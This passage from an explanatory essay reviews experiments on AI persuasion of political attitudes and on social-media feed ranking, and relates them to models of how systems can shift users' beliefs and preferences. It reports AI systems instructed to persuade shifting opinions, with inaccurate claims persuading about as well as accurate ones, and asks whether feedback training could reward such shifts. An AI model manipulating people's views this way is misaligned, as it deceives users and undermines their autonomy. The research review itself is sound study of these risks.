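|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on political attitudes | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders' effect on political attitudes | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (not significant) |
| AI's lead over professional fundraisers in donations | 14.7 pence | 1.4 pence (not significant) |

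This is some of the best evidence about T, because random assignment gives a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. An AI can shift opinions substantially in one conversation, but about 85% of the shift disappears within months. About four and a half months later, the follow-up on donations found no detectable effect from either the AI or the fundraisers. Real people seem to fall between the Bob who recovers after one step and the permanent converts in Carroll and colleagues' long-horizon theorem. We can't tell from two measurements whether the remaining 1.9 points will last.

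A small lasting effect could still matter if people talk to AI systems every day. Hackenburg and colleagues say the consequences may depend on how often people do so. The paid participants gave the AI more sustained attention than many people would give a political message.

The ratings don't show what changed inside people. The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. When limited to short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Much of the effect may therefore be a change in beliefs, which a modeller could treat separately from a change in what people want. The effect is unlikely to be mere politeness towards the researchers, because some of it lasted for months.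 Wording, which elicitation experiments have shown can change people's answers, is also a less likely explanation because the comparison is with a control group.

The researchers instructed these systems to persuade, so the experiments show what effect an AI can have on people's opinions, but not whether training on feedback would lead it to try to persuade people.

### Changing what people see in a feed

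Researchers can study social media's effects on people as they use a real platform. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran a 10-day experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Their software moved posts expressing hostility to political opponents or antidemocratic attitudes up or down the feed. According to Northeastern University, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about 2 points cooler. The researchers compare this to about three years of change in US polarisation. They took their last measurement no later than the day after the experiment, so the result is evidence only of a short-term transition.

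*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five ranking algorithms, four of them designed to reduce polarisation, on 9,386 social media users. It found significant effects on three of ten outcomes chosen in advance: polarisation, positive experiences on the platform and time spent there. It found no significant effect on the others, which included mental health and support for political violence. A feed can therefore change some parts of a person's outlook and not others, which is a reason not to treat θ as a single quantity.

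Both experiments deliberately changed feeds, so they show that people respond to ranking, but not that platforms' own algorithms have the same effect. When researchers working with Meta switched off Facebook's algorithm during the 2020 US election, they detected no change in users' political attitudes, as Costa notes in *Does X’s Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found a different result on X. In 2023, they randomly assigned active US users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, people who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The researchers detected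 no effect on which party people identified with.

Science Media Centre Spain (2026) reported in *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* that nearly 5,000 people took part in the study, and that switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, explains that the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following after the algorithm was turned off.

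This is evidence about T for an algorithm that millions of people used. It doesn't show that the change in people's politics increased engagement. Engagement did rise, but perhaps only because the posts were more engaging, with the political shift as a side effect. To show that training had rewarded the shift, a study would have to find that people clicked more because their views had changed. Researchers could check this kind of link in the 2022 recommender simulation because they had written the rules for how its users behaved.

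The lopsided result also matters for how to model influence. In a DR-MDP, the accounts someone follows are part of s, the state of the world, while their opinions are part of θ. A person's opinions might drift back if left alone, but the accounts they now follow keep supplying the posts that changed them. Turning an algorithm off is therefore not equivalent to never having turned it on. This may partly explain why the Facebook experiment found no effect, since its participants had already been using the algorithm. A null result from switching a system off can't rule out an effect from the years before.
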